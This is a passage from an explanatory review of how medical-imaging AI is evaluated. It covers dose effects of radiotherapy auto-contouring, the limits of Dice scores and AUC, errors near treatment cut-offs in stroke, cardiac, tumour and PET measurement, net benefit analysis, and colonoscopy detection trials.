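Suppose the two programs of the running example outline this parotid gland with Dice scores of 0.89 and 0.90. In the most favourable case for the newer program, both errors are shifts along the dose gradient, and the newer contour is 0.24 mm closer to the truth. Its mean dose reading is then 0.24 Gy more accurate. Even if the gland's real dose fell by that much, under the complication model there would be one fewer patient with dry mouth in about 1,600 when the gland receives 26 Gy, and one fewer in about 110 when it receives 40 Gy. The benefit at 40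 Gy would be worthwhile, but real errors vary in shape and direction, so the true benefit would be smaller.

Researchers have started to predict which corrections matter. An abstract in *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the congress of the European radiotherapy society ESTRO, describes a model trained on 6,902 small local edits to automatic contours. The model used the planned dose and the position of the edit to predict whether the organ's mean dose would change at all, with an AUC of 0.93. Only 16.4 percent of the edits left the mean dose unchanged. This criterion has the same weakness as a significance test against zero, because an edit that changes the mean dose by 0.001 Gy counts as having an effect. A cut-off of 0.5 or 1 Gy would be more useful to a doctor deciding which edits to skip.

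### Newer programs

Today's programs draw better contours than the one Beasley and colleagues tested, and the newer studies mostly find small effects on dose. *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy* covered 25 patients with head and neck cancer. The researchers re-optimised each plan using a commercial program's organ contours and left the target unchanged. The differences in dose to the manually outlined organs were largely negligible, with one outlier for the spinal cord that the researchers judged non-critical. The dose to the target changed by less than 1 Gy on average.

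Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues, in *Large-scale dose evaluation of deep learning organ contours*, automated the planning so they could make many more comparisons. Automatic contours had an effect of 2.0 percent on plans for ordinary (photon) radiotherapy and 2.6 percent on proton plans, and the median effect on complication risk was below 0.3 percent. They take this as a reason for confidence in the programs. That is reasonable for typical patients, but a median can't show how bad the worst contours were.

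*HaN-Seg* (Podobnik, Ibragimov and colleagues, 2024) reports a competition between programs that outline 30 organs in the head and neck from CT and MRI scans. In 2026 the organisers published a dose analysis of the entries. It found no clear correlation between a program's geometric accuracy and whether its contours met the dose criteria, according to the review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026).

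*From images to treatment* (2026), from the organisers' own University of Ljubljana, reports that automatic contours in the head and neck agreed with the reference better on average than two human experts agreed with each other. But 30 percent of the automatic contours were not acceptable in a simplified dose analysis. The university doesn't report how many of the second expert's contours would have passed the same analysis. If about 70 percent of those had passed too, the programs would be doing as well as the expert.

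Hospitals usually have to choose between finished products. Wang, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI‐based auto‐contouring tools in radiotherapy*, compared two of them on 58 organs in 36 patients to decide whether their own hospital should adopt either. Here the average scores are often close, and the failures deserve more attention. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* gives these results for the liver:

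| Program | Contours | Median Dice score | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 99 | 0.952 | 8 (8%) |
| Limbus | 68 | 0.950 | 6 (9%) |
| MIM | 105 | 0.938 | 11 (10%) |
| Radformation | 105 | 0.919 | 13 (12%) |

With about 100 patients, chance could easily produce the differences in outliers, and all four programs had a problem with roughly one liver in ten.

Failures are also more serious in some organs than others. *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool* tested Ethos, another commercial program, on routine patients with tumours in many parts of the body. Failures were few and often occurred with unusual anatomy or image flaws, but they frequently affected the spinal cord and optic nerves. Both have limits on their maximum dose, so one missed section can matter even when the rest of the contour is perfect.

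### When the measure changes the verdict

Whether two contours count as equivalent also depends on what researchers measure. Rashad and colleagues collected scans of 209 head and neck patients with five sets of organ contours each, one by doctors and four by commercial programs. They made a plan from each set with each of three beam arrangements, or 3,135 plans in all. For every plan, they compared the dose inside the contour used for planning with the dose inside each of the other four. If the difference was below a tolerance, the two contours were equivalent for that organ in that plan. (This is a check on single organs, unlike the equivalence tests on averages discussed earlier.)

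Rashad and colleagues then simulated errors of 0 to 10 mm in the patient's position, with 1,000 courses of treatment at each level. As the errors grew, the differences in dose between contours generally shrank, so more pairs of contours counted as equivalent. Errors in position blur the dose that an organ receives, and this blur outweighs the effect of errors in the contour. But the differences in complication risk between the same plans generally grew, and fewer pairs counted as equivalent.

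The pattern held for all three beam arrangements, but not for every organ. For parotid glands that didn't overlap the target, the dose differences grew too, and for the submandibular glands both kinds of difference shrank.

The steepening risk curve can explain the contradiction. Here is an invented example with Rashad's values for the spinal cord, treating each dose as an EUD:

| Errors in position | Dose inside the two contours | Difference in dose | Difference in risk |
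|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 and 43 Gy | 3 Gy | 1.0 percentage points |
| Large | 50 and 52 Gy | 2 Gy | 2.8 percentage points |

With a tolerance of 2.5 Gy, the contours are equivalent only when the errors are large, but with a tolerance of 2 percentage points of risk, only when the errors are small.

Rashad and colleagues conclude that dose measures may be poor stand-ins for clinical effect, and that checks on contours should include a measure such as complication risk. Complication risk is closer to what patients care about, but it is still a surrogate, calculated from the same dose by a model with uncertain parameters. The study did not measure actual complications. The largest simulated errors are bigger than any that occur in practice, so the conflict probably matters less in a department that checks the patient's position with a scan before each session.

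Rashad and colleagues calculated the tolerance at which 90 percent of pairs would pass and checked whether it rose or fell as the errors grew. This was a sensible alternative to picking one tolerance.

### Contouring time and doctors' acceptance

If better contours of healthy organs rarely change the dose much, the best argument for these programs is the time they save. The University of Ljubljana estimates that manual contouring in the head and neck takes up to two hours per patient.

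*Comprehensive and clinically accurate head and neck cancer organs-at-risk delineation* (2022) describes a program that contours 42 organs, trained on 176 patients and tested on 1,327 from six other institutions. Doctors judged that 98 percent of its contours needed minor revision or none, and the researchers estimate a 90 percent cut in workload. Later ratings are good but more modest. In the 25-patient planning study, four oncologists rated 259 contours, and every organ had a mean score above 4, which stands for "acceptable with corrections". Researchers at the University of Ljubljana report a mean of 3.9 on a scale where 5 is clinically acceptable.

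Acceptance of a contour is easier to obtain than a dose calculation, but it can make a program look better than it is. Buchner and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little scrutiny, which is a particular risk when a contour looks complete and plausible.

The Dice score is a weak guide to editing time as well. Buchner and colleagues summarize a 2020 study by Vaassen and colleagues, who timed the correction of organ contours in 20 lung cancer patients. The measure that best tracked the time was the added path length, the length of outline that someone has to draw or redraw:

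| Score | Correlation with editing time |
|---|---|
| Added path length | 0.87 |
| Surface Dice | −0.69 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.64 |
| Dice score | −0.32 |

However, added path length had a correlation of only −0.38 with the share of time saved compared with drawing the organ from scratch. A long correction to a large organ can save much more time than a short correction to a small one.

Ratings and scores can also conflict on individual contours. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, reviewers passed some oesophagus and bladder contours that had poor scores, and failed one lung contour that had good scores, in a patient with a partly collapsed lung. An oesophagus contour that stops a few slices short scores badly, but a doctor can extend it in moments, whereas a ragged boundary along the whole organ takes far longer to fix.

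All of these measures assume that somebody will correct the contours. Poel and colleagues question that, because most of their imperfect contours made no relevant difference to the dose. If software could reliably identify the contours that don't need correcting, doctors could leave them alone, which would save more time than any improvement in the Dice score. The risk is that the software would clear a contour that does need correcting. With Ethos, the rare failures were often in the spinal cord and optic nerves, where a missed error could paralyse or blind the patient.

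## Measurements that decide treatment at a cut-off

Radiation dose changes gradually with a contour, but some treatment decisions depend on whether a single number calculated from the contour is above or below a cut-off. For these decisions, the value of a better contour depends on how many patients are close to the cut-off.

### From a contour to a number

| Number | How a program gets it from the contour | A decision that depends on it |
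|---|---|---|
| Volume | Counts the voxels inside and multiplies by the volume of one voxel | Whether to remove a clot after a stroke |
| Diameter | Finds the longest straight line inside the contour on any one slice | Whether a tumour has grown enough to change the drug |
| Ejection fraction | Compares the heart's main pumping chamber when fullest and when emptiest | Whether to implant a defibrillator |

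These calculations use little of the information in the contour. A program can miss tissue on one side of a tumour, include the same amount of healthy tissue on the other, and still get the right volume. A diameter depends on only two points of the boundary.

The patient's treatment depends on whether the measurement is above or below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 70 mL, a patient whose true volume is 20 mL gets the same recommendation whether the program measures 12 mL or 28 mL. For a patient whose true volume is 68 mL, an error of 3 mL can reverse the recommendation.

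### How many patients land on the wrong side

Suppose a program measures a volume 8 mL too high. The patient lands on the wrong side of the cut-off only if the true volume is in the 8 mL just below it. If true volumes are spread evenly around the cut-off, with a share $f$ of all patients in each millilitre, an error of this size misclassifies a share $8f$ of the patients it affects. An error of 8 mL in the other direction does the same to patients just above the cut-off. Averaging over all the errors gives

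$$\text{share misclassified} = f \times \text{mean absolute error}$$

The formula assumes that the errors are about the same size for everyone near the cut-off. If they also follow a bell curve centred on zero, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 times their standard deviation.

In the running example, the newer program's shortfall from a perfect Dice score is about 9 percent smaller than the older program's. Suppose the standard deviation of its volume errors is smaller by a similar proportion, 9 mL instead of 10 mL. If the true volumes are spread evenly from 0 to 140 mL, $f$ is 1/140. With a cut-off of 70 mL, the older program misclassifies 7.98/140, or 5.7 percent of patients, and the newer one 7.18/140, or 5.1 percent. The newer program puts about six more patients in every 1,000 on the correct side of the cut-off.

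The chance of a mistake depends on how far the patient's true volume is from the cut-off:

| Distance from the cut-off | Chance of landing on the wrong side, older program | Newer program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mL | 46% | 46% |
| 5 mL | 31% | 29% |
| 10 mL | 16% | 13% |
| 20 mL | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 40 mL | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Patients about 10 mL from the cut-off gain the most from the better program. For those within a millilitre or two, either program puts the measurement on the wrong side of the cut-off nearly half the time.

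The benefit also depends on how many patients are near the cut-off. If only one patient in 1,000 has a measurement in each millilitre around it, the same improvement corrects fewer than one decision in 1,000. A test set full of borderline patients would make the newer program look much more useful than it would be in an ordinary clinic.

A program that measures every volume 8 mL too high also misclassifies 5.7 percent of patients, but it puts all of them above the cut-off. Random errors move about as many patients up as down, so the hospital treats roughly the right number of people, though some are the wrong people. Comparing the average measurements of two methods reveals a constant error like the 8 mL one but misses random errors.

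The formula gives every mistake equal weight. If a cut-off is set where a treatment's benefits and risks balance, a patient close to it will do about equally well with or without the treatment, so a mistake about that patient does little harm. Whether a particular cut-off is set at that point is a medical question.

### Stroke and the 70 mL limit

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery to the brain. Some tissue, called the core, dies quickly. A wider region around it gets too little blood but can survive if doctors reopen the artery in time. In a thrombectomy, a specialist passes a thin tube into the artery and removes the clot.

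For patients who arrive late, doctors need to know how much tissue is left to save. *Thrombectomy for Stroke at 6 to 16 Hours* (Albers, Marks and colleagues, 2018) reports the DEFUSE 3 trial, which tested thrombectomy in people who were last known to be well 6 to 16 hours earlier. To qualify, a patient needed a core smaller than 70 mL, at least 15 mL of tissue that could still be saved, and a region of poor blood flow at least 1.8 times the size of the core. A program called RAPID calculated these volumes from CT or MRI scans.

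The trial stopped early because thrombectomy worked so well. After 90 days, 45 percent of the patients who had it could live independently, compared with 17 percent of those who received only standard medical care. The trial's rules for choosing patients then became common, and developers of newer programs often test whether their software would select the same people.

*Comparison of two automated CT perfusion software packages* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2024) compared RAPID with a newer program from the Korean company JLK on CT scans from 327 patients. The mean difference in core volume was only 0.5 mL, but the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95 percent of the differences, were −21 and +22 mL. These limits imply a standard deviation of about 11 mL, close to the one in the worked example.

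However, at least one of the programs measured a core of zero in 237 of these patients, and the difference is zero whenever both did. For the other 90, the confidence interval for the average difference implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 19 mL. If volumes were spread evenly from 0 to 140 mL, differences that large would put the two programs on opposite sides of the cut-off in about 11 percent of patients.

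Two programs can also agree and both be wrong. MRI within three hours showed dead tissue in 187 of the patients, and RAPID had measured a core of zero in 123 of those 187. Most of the missed areas were probably small, so the error would rarely affect a treatment decision at the 70 mL cut-off.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative validation of automated perfusion analysis software for ischemic penumbra estimation*, compared RAPID with JLK's software for MRI and applied the DEFUSE 3 rules to 163 patients. The programs gave different verdicts for 19 of them:

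| Verdict | Patients | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs would allow thrombectomy | 58 | |
| Neither would | 86 | |
| Only JLK's would | 15 | RAPID measured a core above 70 mL in 13 |
| Only RAPID would | 4 | JLK's program found too little tissue to save, in volume or relative to the core |

The study, some of whose researchers work for JLK, calls this agreement substantial, the conventional label for its kappa of 0.76 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance). Yet about one patient in nine would get a different recommendation. All the disagreements over the core limit went the same way, which suggests that RAPID systematically measures larger cores on these scans.

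The settings of a single product can matter even more. Thormann, Faltass and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of CT-perfusion software packages and validation with true infarct core*, studied 65 patients whose arteries doctors had reopened almost completely. They compared the cores that software had measured before the arteries were reopened with the dead tissue visible on a later CT scan, which had a median volume of 7 mL. One Siemens program put the median core at 41 mL with its default settings, 18 mL with extra smoothing and 24 mL with a different definition of dead tissue. Changing a setting can therefore shift the median by far more than the 1 mL improvement in the worked example.

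The errors in individual patients had standard deviations of 34 to 41 mL, although some of this variation may come from tissue that died between the scan and the operation. The programs still sorted about 90 percent of patients correctly at cut-offs above 60 mL. But three quarters of the patients had less than 27 mL of dead tissue, so a program that called every stroke small would have been right at least three quarters of the time.

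*Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, advises hospitals to check cut-offs from trials that used RAPID locally before applying them to other software.

Teichmann, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Siemens Healthineers’ StrokeSegApp for automated diffusion and perfusion lesion segmentation*, compared a program's contours with a radiologist's. In the 56 patients who resembled those in the trials, the program's mean Dice score was 0.61 for the infarct core and 0.80 for the region of poor blood flow. The two sets of contours gave the same result on DEFUSE 3 eligibility in 50 of the 56 patients, although a segmentation paper might describe a Dice score of 0.61 as poor. In all five patients whom the program wrongly excluded, it had found too little salvageable tissue.

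In one patient in the wider study, the program overestimated the core by 64 mL, with a Dice score of 0.87. Teichmann and colleagues say that such an error would not typically matter clinically. The volumes support this, because an excess of 64 mL can give a Dice score of 0.87 only if the true core is larger than about 200 mL, so both measurements were far above the cut-off. But if the true core is 65 mL and a program's contour includes all of it plus another 10 mL, the measured volume crosses the cut-off even though the Dice score is 0.93.

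### The cut-off moved

DEFUSE 3 excluded patients with cores larger than 70 mL, so it couldn't show that thrombectomy fails in them. According to *Current perspectives on endovascular therapy for large core ischemic stroke*, early trials left these patients out because doctors thought thrombectomy would be futile or unsafe when so much of the brain was already dead. Three trials published in 2013 had also found no benefit from thrombectomy, so researchers wanted to start with the patients most likely to respond.

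Most patients in DEFUSE 3 were far below the limit, with a median core of about 10 mL. *Recanalization Therapy for Acute Ischemic Stroke with Large Vessel Occlusion*, a 2021 review, reports similar medians, from 6 to 12 mL, in four trials that used this kind of imaging. It argues that the limits were probably too strict and excluded many people who could have benefited.

Later trials tested this directly. The SELECT2 trial set no upper limit on the size of the core. Sarraj, Hassan and colleagues (2024) analysed 336 of its patients in *Endovascular Thrombectomy for Large Ischemic Stroke Across Ischemic Injury and Penumbra Profiles*. An odds ratio above 1 means that patients who had thrombectomy tended to have less disability after 90 days.

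| Core volume | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 70 mL or more | 1.63 (1.23 to 2.16) |
| 100 mL or more | 1.41 (0.99 to 2.02) |
| 150 mL or more | 1.47 (0.84 to 2.56) |

The intervals for 100 and 150 mL include 1, so the evidence for the largest cores is weak. But the three groups overlap, and each is smaller than the one before, which widens the intervals. The estimates don't suggest that the benefit ends at 70 mL or at any other volume in the table.

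Patients with larger cores still did worse. Among those who had thrombectomy, the odds of a better outcome fell by about 8 percent for every extra 10 mL of core volume. A measurement can therefore predict how well a patient will do without showing whether treatment will help, and a cut-off for treatment needs evidence about the effect of treatment.

The Chinese ANGEL-ASPECT trial, which included some patients with cores of 70 to 100 mL, also stopped early because thrombectomy helped, according to UNMC's *Endovascular Therapy Works for Ischemic Strokes With Large Cores, Trials Affirm* (2023). Five of six trials in patients with large cores were positive. However, *Effectiveness of endovascular thrombectomy in large-core ischemic stroke* notes that their selection of patients often favoured younger people who had been in good health before the stroke.

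The American guideline changed accordingly. *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) recommends thrombectomy for selected patients with large cores up to 24 hours after the stroke begins. These recommendations use ASPECTS instead of millilitres. ASPECTS is a score that starts at 10 and loses a point for each region of the affected territory that looks damaged on a CT scan. Between 6 and 24 hours, for example, patients under 80 with scores of 3 to 5 qualify if they meet the other conditions.

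Thirteen of the 19 disagreements between RAPID and JLK's MRI software were about the 70 mL limit. For patients who qualify under the newer recommendations, such a disagreement no longer decides whether they get the operation.

A cut-off in the wrong place can also cancel the benefit of a more accurate measurement. In the worked example, the newer program corrects six decisions in every 1,000. Three of these patients have true volumes below 70 mL and now get thrombectomy. The other three have true volumes above 70 mL and no longer get the operation, which they would have received because of the older program's errors. If thrombectomy helps patients equally on both sides of 70 mL, the patients as a group are no better off.

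### Ejection fraction and corrections of more than 5 points

The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that each beat pumps out. A program outlines the ventricle on ultrasound when it is fullest and when it is emptiest, estimates both volumes, and calculates

$$\text{ejection fraction} = \frac{\text{full volume} - \text{empty volume}}{\text{full volume}}$$

A left ventricle that holds 120 mL when full and 75 mL after contracting has an ejection fraction of 37.5 percent. Many doctors consider an implanted defibrillator when the ejection fraction is 35 percent or lower. If a segmentation program overestimates the contracted volume by 4 mL, the result drops to 34.2 percent, which is below the cut-off. If it overestimates both volumes by 10 percent, the errors cancel and the result is still 37.5 percent. Dice scores for the two contours don't distinguish between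 these cases.

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) compared an AI program with sonographers, the specialists who perform the ultrasound. Each of 3,495 ultrasound examinations was randomly assigned to the AI or a sonographer for a first estimate of the ejection fraction. A cardiologist who didn't know which had made the estimate then gave the final value. The main endpoint was how often the cardiologist changed the estimate by more than 5 percentage points, which happened in 16.8 percent of the AI group and 27.2 percent of the sonographer group (p < 0.001).

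The trial tested software that is now several years old, but its endpoint is still a useful model, because it ignores small corrections and measures what a doctor did with the output. It also has two weaknesses. A cardiologist who sees a plausible first estimate may simply leave it alone. To guard against this, He and colleagues compared the final values with an earlier cardiologist's reading of the same examination. The average gap was 6.3 points in the AI group and 7.2 in the sonographer group, so the AI still came out ahead. (Both gaps are larger than 5 points, so a correction that counted as substantial in this trial is smaller than the typical difference between two cardiologists.)

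The other weakness is that the effect of a 5-point correction on treatment depends on the patient. A correction from 62 to 56 percent counts towards the endpoint but would rarely change treatment. A correction from 37 to 34 percent doesn't count, although it could lead to the patient getting a defibrillator.

The formula for misclassification also works for disagreement between two readings. Suppose 1 percent of patients fall in each percentage point around the cut-off of 35, an invented figure that a hospital could replace with its own. Gaps of 6.3 and 7.2 points would then put the two readings on opposite sides of the cut-off in 6.3 and 7.2 percent of patients. The smaller gap would mean about nine fewer conflicting recommendations per 1,000 patients, a smaller but more concrete benefit than the ten-point difference in the trial's main endpoint.

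### Diameters and growth between scans

Oncologists often judge a drug by whether tumours grow. Under RECIST, the standard rules, a 20 percent increase in the sum of the tumours' longest diameters generally counts as progression, and the patient may then have to change drugs.

In *Opportunistic Promptable Segmentation*, Church, Warner and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns the arrows and lines radiologists leave on CT scans into full contours. They reported the error in the longest diameter as well as the Dice score, because the diameter error has more direct clinical meaning. The average diameter error was 11.1 percent, compared with 12.0 percent for the next-best program. For a tumour 30 mm across, those are errors of 3.3 and 3.6 mm.

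Doctors judge growth by comparing measurements from two scans, and both measurements have errors. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the better program would measure at least 20 percent growth in a single unchanged tumour in about 18 percent of comparisons, and the other program would do so in about 20 percent. These mistakes should be less common in practice, because a program that overestimates a tumour once will probably overestimate it again, and adding up several tumours averages out some of the error. But the accuracy of a single measurement isn't enough to judge a program that doctors would use to track growth, so researchers would have to test it on pairs of scans.

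Long, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Measures of Pure Ground-Glass Nodules from an Artificial Intelligence Software*, compared an AI program's measurements of faint lung nodules with those of radiologists. They decided in advance that differences between −30 and +20 percent would be clinically acceptable, because only larger differences count as a significant change in a nodule. The limits of agreement were inside this range in all three groups of patients, and the widest were −19 to +15 percent.

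Those limits suit the question of whether a nodule has changed, but they are too loose for deciding treatment at a fixed cut-off. If surgeons operated on nodules above 10 mm, a program could measure a 12 mm nodule as 8.4 mm and still be within the limits, and the patient would miss the operation.

Long and colleagues also tested how well the diameter identifies invasive cancers. The AUC was about 0.017 higher for the program's diameters than for the radiologists' in each group. The gain was significant in the group of 198 nodules (p = 0.027) but not in the groups of 99 and 91. Because the AUC summarizes performance across all cut-offs, even the significant gain doesn't show how many patients would fall on the other side of the cut-off a surgeon uses.

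### Tumour volume on PET

In a PET scan, doctors inject a radioactive tracer that collects in active tumours. The total volume of these tumours throughout the body, called the metabolic tumour volume, helps predict how a patient will do, and researchers use it to sort patients into risk groups.

Kataria, Sabin and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models*, asked whether the Dice score can show which programs measure this volume well. They ran five published programs on scans of 489 patients with tumours:

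| Program | Mean Dice score | Mean error in tumour volume |
|---|---|---|
| CW nnU-Net | 0.896 | 6.6% |
| LesionTracer | 0.895 | 7.3% |
| IKIM | 0.877 | 10.3% |
| Hussain | 0.848 | 14.8% |
| BAMF | 0.793 | 35.6% |

The Dice score and the volume error ranked the five programs in the same order. The comparison covered only five programs, and all of them had trained on these same patients, so the errors would probably be larger in new patients. Kataria and colleagues also cite an earlier study of lung tumours in which different methods did best on the two measures. Still, the result supports using the Dice score to choose between programs.

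LesionTracer was much less reliable for individual patients. To test this, Kataria and colleagues measured each patient with a version of the model whose last stage of training had excluded that patient. An earlier stage had included every patient, so the results may still be too favorable. The mean Dice score was 0.77 and the mean volume error was 37.5 percent, though the median error was only 17.6 percent.

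They then set cut-offs at a Dice score of 0.80 and a volume error of 25 percent. If the Dice score were a perfect guide to volume error, every patient above 0.80 would have an error below 25 percent, and every patient below 0.80 would have a larger one. This was wrong for 82 of the 489 patients, or 17 percent. Half of the 82 had a Dice score above 0.80 but a volume error above 25 percent, and the other half had the reverse.

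The reason is that the Dice score adds up a program's two kinds of error, tumour that it misses and healthy tissue that it includes, while the volume error is the difference between them. Here are two invented contours of a tumour with a true volume of 100 mL:

| Contour | Tumour missed | Healthy tissue included | Dice score | Volume error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 mL | 25 mL | 0.75 | 0% |
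| B | 0 mL | 30 mL | 0.87 | 30% |

Contour A is the less accurate outline, but its volume is exactly right because the volume it wrongly includes equals the volume it wrongly leaves out. In the patients Kataria and colleagues studied, about a third of the wrongly labelled volume cancelled out in this way. A Dice score of 0.89 allows a volume error of up to 25 percent, and most of LesionTracer's scores in this test were below 0.89.

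The figure of 82 patients depends on the thresholds of 0.80 and 25 percent, which Kataria and colleagues say only illustrate the mismatch and are not proposed as clinical limits. No doctor changes treatment because a volume error passes 25 percent, so 82 is not a count of patients whose care would have changed. A patient with a true volume of 500 mL could have a 30 percent error and stay in the same risk group, while a 5 percent error could move a patient near the boundary into a different group.

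How well the Dice score reflects the error in volume also depends on the units. The score tracked the percentage error fairly closely (a correlation of −0.75) but was almost unrelated to the error in millilitres (−0.08). Only one patient was among both the 25 with the largest percentage errors and the 25 with the largest errors in millilitres. If doctors define a risk group by a volume in millilitres, the error in millilitres determines which patients end up on the wrong side of the cut-off.

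Even an accurate total tumour volume can mislead when a decision depends on whether a tumour is present. In 236 of the 489 patients, each of the five programs missed at least one tumour, though not always the same one. The missed tumours were mostly small and faint, and in LesionTracer's held-out results they typically made up 0.3 percent of the patient's total tumour volume. Missing them would hardly affect a risk group based on volume, but a single small tumour in a distant organ can change the stage of a cancer, and with it the treatment.

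Kataria and colleagues recommend that researchers report each patient's volume error and the number of missed tumours alongside the Dice score. They leave it to future work to test whether the errors would change doctors' assessments. For a volume that decides treatment, that test means counting the patients whom the program puts on the wrong side of a cut-off already in clinical use.

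## Diagnosis: extra detections, false alarms and patient outcomes

When a clinic chooses a cut-off for a program's score, it fixes the program's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. These two rates define the program's operating point on its ROC curve, and the rest of the curve does not affect the clinic's patients.

### Why a higher AUC may not help

The AUC averages sensitivity over every possible false-alarm rate, including rates that no clinic would accept. Here are two invented programs:

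| Share of healthy people flagged | Cancers found by program X | Cancers found by program Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 45% |
| 10% | 70% | 62% |
| 30% | 84% | 92% |
| 50% | 92% | 98% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Program Y has the higher AUC, and with enough patients the difference would be highly statistically significant. But in the British mammogram study described earlier, the radiologists flagged only about 5 percent of healthy women. At that false alarm rate, program X finds 60 of every 100 cancers and program Y finds 45. Program Y would be better for a task where many false alarms are acceptable, such as deciding which scans a radiologist should read first.

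Comparing two methods at the operating points they actually use is also difficult because their false-alarm rates usually differ. Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan and 100 of them are ill. Method A finds 80 of the ill patients and raises 90 false alarms, while method B finds 82 and raises 99. Method B may be better, or it may be no better than method A with a slightly lower cut-off. Either way, the clinic has to decide whether finding two more ill patients is worth nine more false alarms.

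### Threshold probability and net benefit

In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way to make this trade-off explicit. It starts from the threshold probability, the probability of disease at which a doctor and patient would be undecided about whether to act. Suppose they would be undecided about a biopsy at a 10 percent probability of cancer. Of ten patients with that probability, on average one has cancer and nine don't. The biopsy's benefit to the one must then equal its combined harm to the other nine, so the harm of a false alarm is one ninth of the benefit of a true positive.

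For any threshold probability $p$, the same reasoning gives a false alarm a weight of $p/(1-p)$. Net benefit subtracts the weighted false positives (FP) from the true positives (TP) and divides by the number of patients $n$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a threshold of 10 percent, the net benefit is (80 − 90/9)/1,000, or 0.070, for method A and (82 − 99/9)/1,000, or 0.071, for method B. Using method B instead of method A is therefore equivalent to finding one more ill patient in every 1,000 with no extra false alarms.

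| Threshold probability | False alarms that cancel out one true positive | Method A | Method B | Biopsy everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0 |
| 18% | 4.5 | 0.060 | 0.060 | −0.100 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.020 | 0.016 | −0.500 |

A low threshold suits a minor procedure for a dangerous disease, and a high one suits a risky operation. At a threshold of 40 percent, method B is worse than method A, because its nine extra false alarms outweigh the two extra patients it finds. At 2 percent, both methods are worse than doing a biopsy on every patient.

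A significance test on sensitivity would not show this. With 100,000 patients instead of 1,000, method B's gain in sensitivity from 80 to 82 percent would have a p-value below 0.001, but method B would still be the wrong choice at a threshold of 40 percent. The AUC doesn't show it either, because for a method that outputs only yes or no, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.85 for method A and 0.855 for method B at every threshold.

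Methods A and B give fixed answers, so their counts are the same in every row. When a program returns a probability, researchers move its cut-off along with the threshold and plot the net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve. The curve also shows the fault in the ovarian tumour model whose estimates are a hundred times too low. Its AUC is still 0.91, but its net benefit at a threshold of 10 percent is zero.

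### Criticisms of net benefit

Critics object that nobody knows the right threshold. One doctor might choose 10 percent and another 25, and they would prefer different methods. Defenders reply that the doctors have a real disagreement about the harm of a biopsy, and that a decision curve shows whether it changes which method is preferred. Other scores also contain a weight, but it is implicit. Averaging sensitivity and specificity ranks methods the same way net benefit does when the threshold equals the share of patients who are ill. In the example that share is 10 percent, which could be far too low a threshold for a dangerous operation.

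Net benefit also depends on how common the disease is, and researchers often include a larger share of ill patients in their test sets than a clinic would see. If 500 of the 1,000 patients were ill and both methods kept their sensitivity and specificity, method B would have the higher net benefit at a threshold of 40 percent (0.373 against 0.367). Unless researchers recalculate net benefit with the share of ill patients in the intended clinic, they can recommend the wrong method.

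Differences in net benefit are often tiny, and some researchers want to report p-values for them. Vickers and others have argued against this because a clinic that must choose today should choose the method with the higher expected net benefit, even if the difference is not significant. This argument holds when switching is free, but the confidence interval matters a great deal when a new program costs money and the clinic can wait for more data.

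Another criticism of net benefit is that it counts every true positive equally, whether the program found a lethal cancer or a growth that would never have caused harm. Researchers can address this by counting only disease that needs treatment, but they often don't know which disease that is, as with AI for colonoscopy.

### More adenomas

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel, looks for small growths called polyps and removes them. Adenomas are the most important polyps because some turn into cancer. AI programs analyse the video during the examination and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides what to do.

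Trials of these programs mostly report the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a surrogate measure, used in place of the outcome patients care about, bowel cancer. Researchers use surrogates because they give faster answers. A trial with about 600 patients in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the adenoma detection rate from 37 to 45 percent. Showing that AI lowers the ten-year risk of cancer from 82 to 71 per 10,000 would take nearly 100,000 people in each group and ten years of follow-up.

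Two guidelines report the effect on detection. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) published Sultan and colleagues' *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025). The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) published *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The ESGE figures come from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients:

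| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 36.7% | 44.7% | 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28) |
| At least one advanced lesion found | 11.5% | 12.7% | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) |
| Harmless polyps found | 28.8% | 34.0% | 1.11 (1.04 to 1.19) |

Adenoma detection rises by 8 percentage points, with an interval of 6 to 10 according to Sultan and colleagues. Nobody seriously disputes that this rise is real. For advanced lesions, which are the most likely to become cancer, Sultan and colleagues estimate a rise of 2 points, with an interval of 0 to 4. The percentages in the table differ by only 1.2 points, but applying the pooled ratio to the 11.5 percent gives 1.8, or about 2.

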